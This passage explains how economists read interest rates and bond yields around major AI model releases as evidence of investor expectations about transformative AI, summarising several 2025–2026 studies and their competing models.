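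The level of interest rates is ambiguous in the same way as an ordinary growth forecast. Low rates could mean that investors expect no superhuman AI, or that they expect it to do little for growth. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in rates.

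### Bond yields when new models come out

The reaction of interest rates to sudden news about AI bears more directly on where the two models differ. If investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought, the change in rates should reflect the effects they expect from faster progress.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major AI releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

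To test whether this was luck, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times using random dates within each year. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, a change as large as the real one had about a 4 percent chance of arising by luck over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and a 13 percent chance over 30 days on either side.

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The predicted arrival date of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that brought good news about AI progress. Under the theory, yields should have risen around those releases if investors believed that better AI means faster growth.

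In a simple model, the average release lowered expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to almost 1.5 points a year, a large fall for an economy that normally grows by 2 to 3 percent. Andrews and Farboodi find such numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

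The paper's conclusion has become more cautious. The first version covered 15 release dates, and MIT Sloan reported that the results could mean investors doubted AI would raise consumption growth. The 2026 version concludes only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and leaves open whether they expect growth to rise or fall.

Even that conclusion is uncertain. More than half the releases came in 2025, often so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The same method detected no lasting response in the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the companies. Share prices are far more volatile than bond yields, which could hide a real response, but it would be odd if these releases affected government bonds more than Nvidia's shares.

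### Why prices do not reveal beliefs directly

Economists have since proposed several ways in which good news about AI could lower interest rates while raising expected growth, but the effect on rates depends heavily on the details of the model. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, people compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent.

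A second paper by Maresca, described by the newsletter publisher Blockworks, gets the opposite result. In its model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept a lower return. An investor who expects explosive growth could therefore predict very high interest rates or rates near zero, depending on who they think will receive the income.

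Ricardo Caballero suggests a related explanation: AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of the gain, and the extra savings push rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. That explanation has less support, because Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of insurance against a US default.

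The effect of growth on real interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. In some models that Andrews and Farboodi cite, growth brings new kinds of goods and real rates need not rise. For example, someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a good reason to save for it.

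Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. The combined effect was close to zero. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's second paper. But Andrews and Farboodi's results stayed similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, so the difference may not be reliable.

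Company spending suggests higher expectations of growth than bond yields do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer that the largest American technology firms expect fast economic growth, though with great uncertainty. Their evidence is that the firms are investing so much that they risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. But the investment could also pay off in an economy growing at an ordinary rate, if AI companies mainly took income from workers and other firms.
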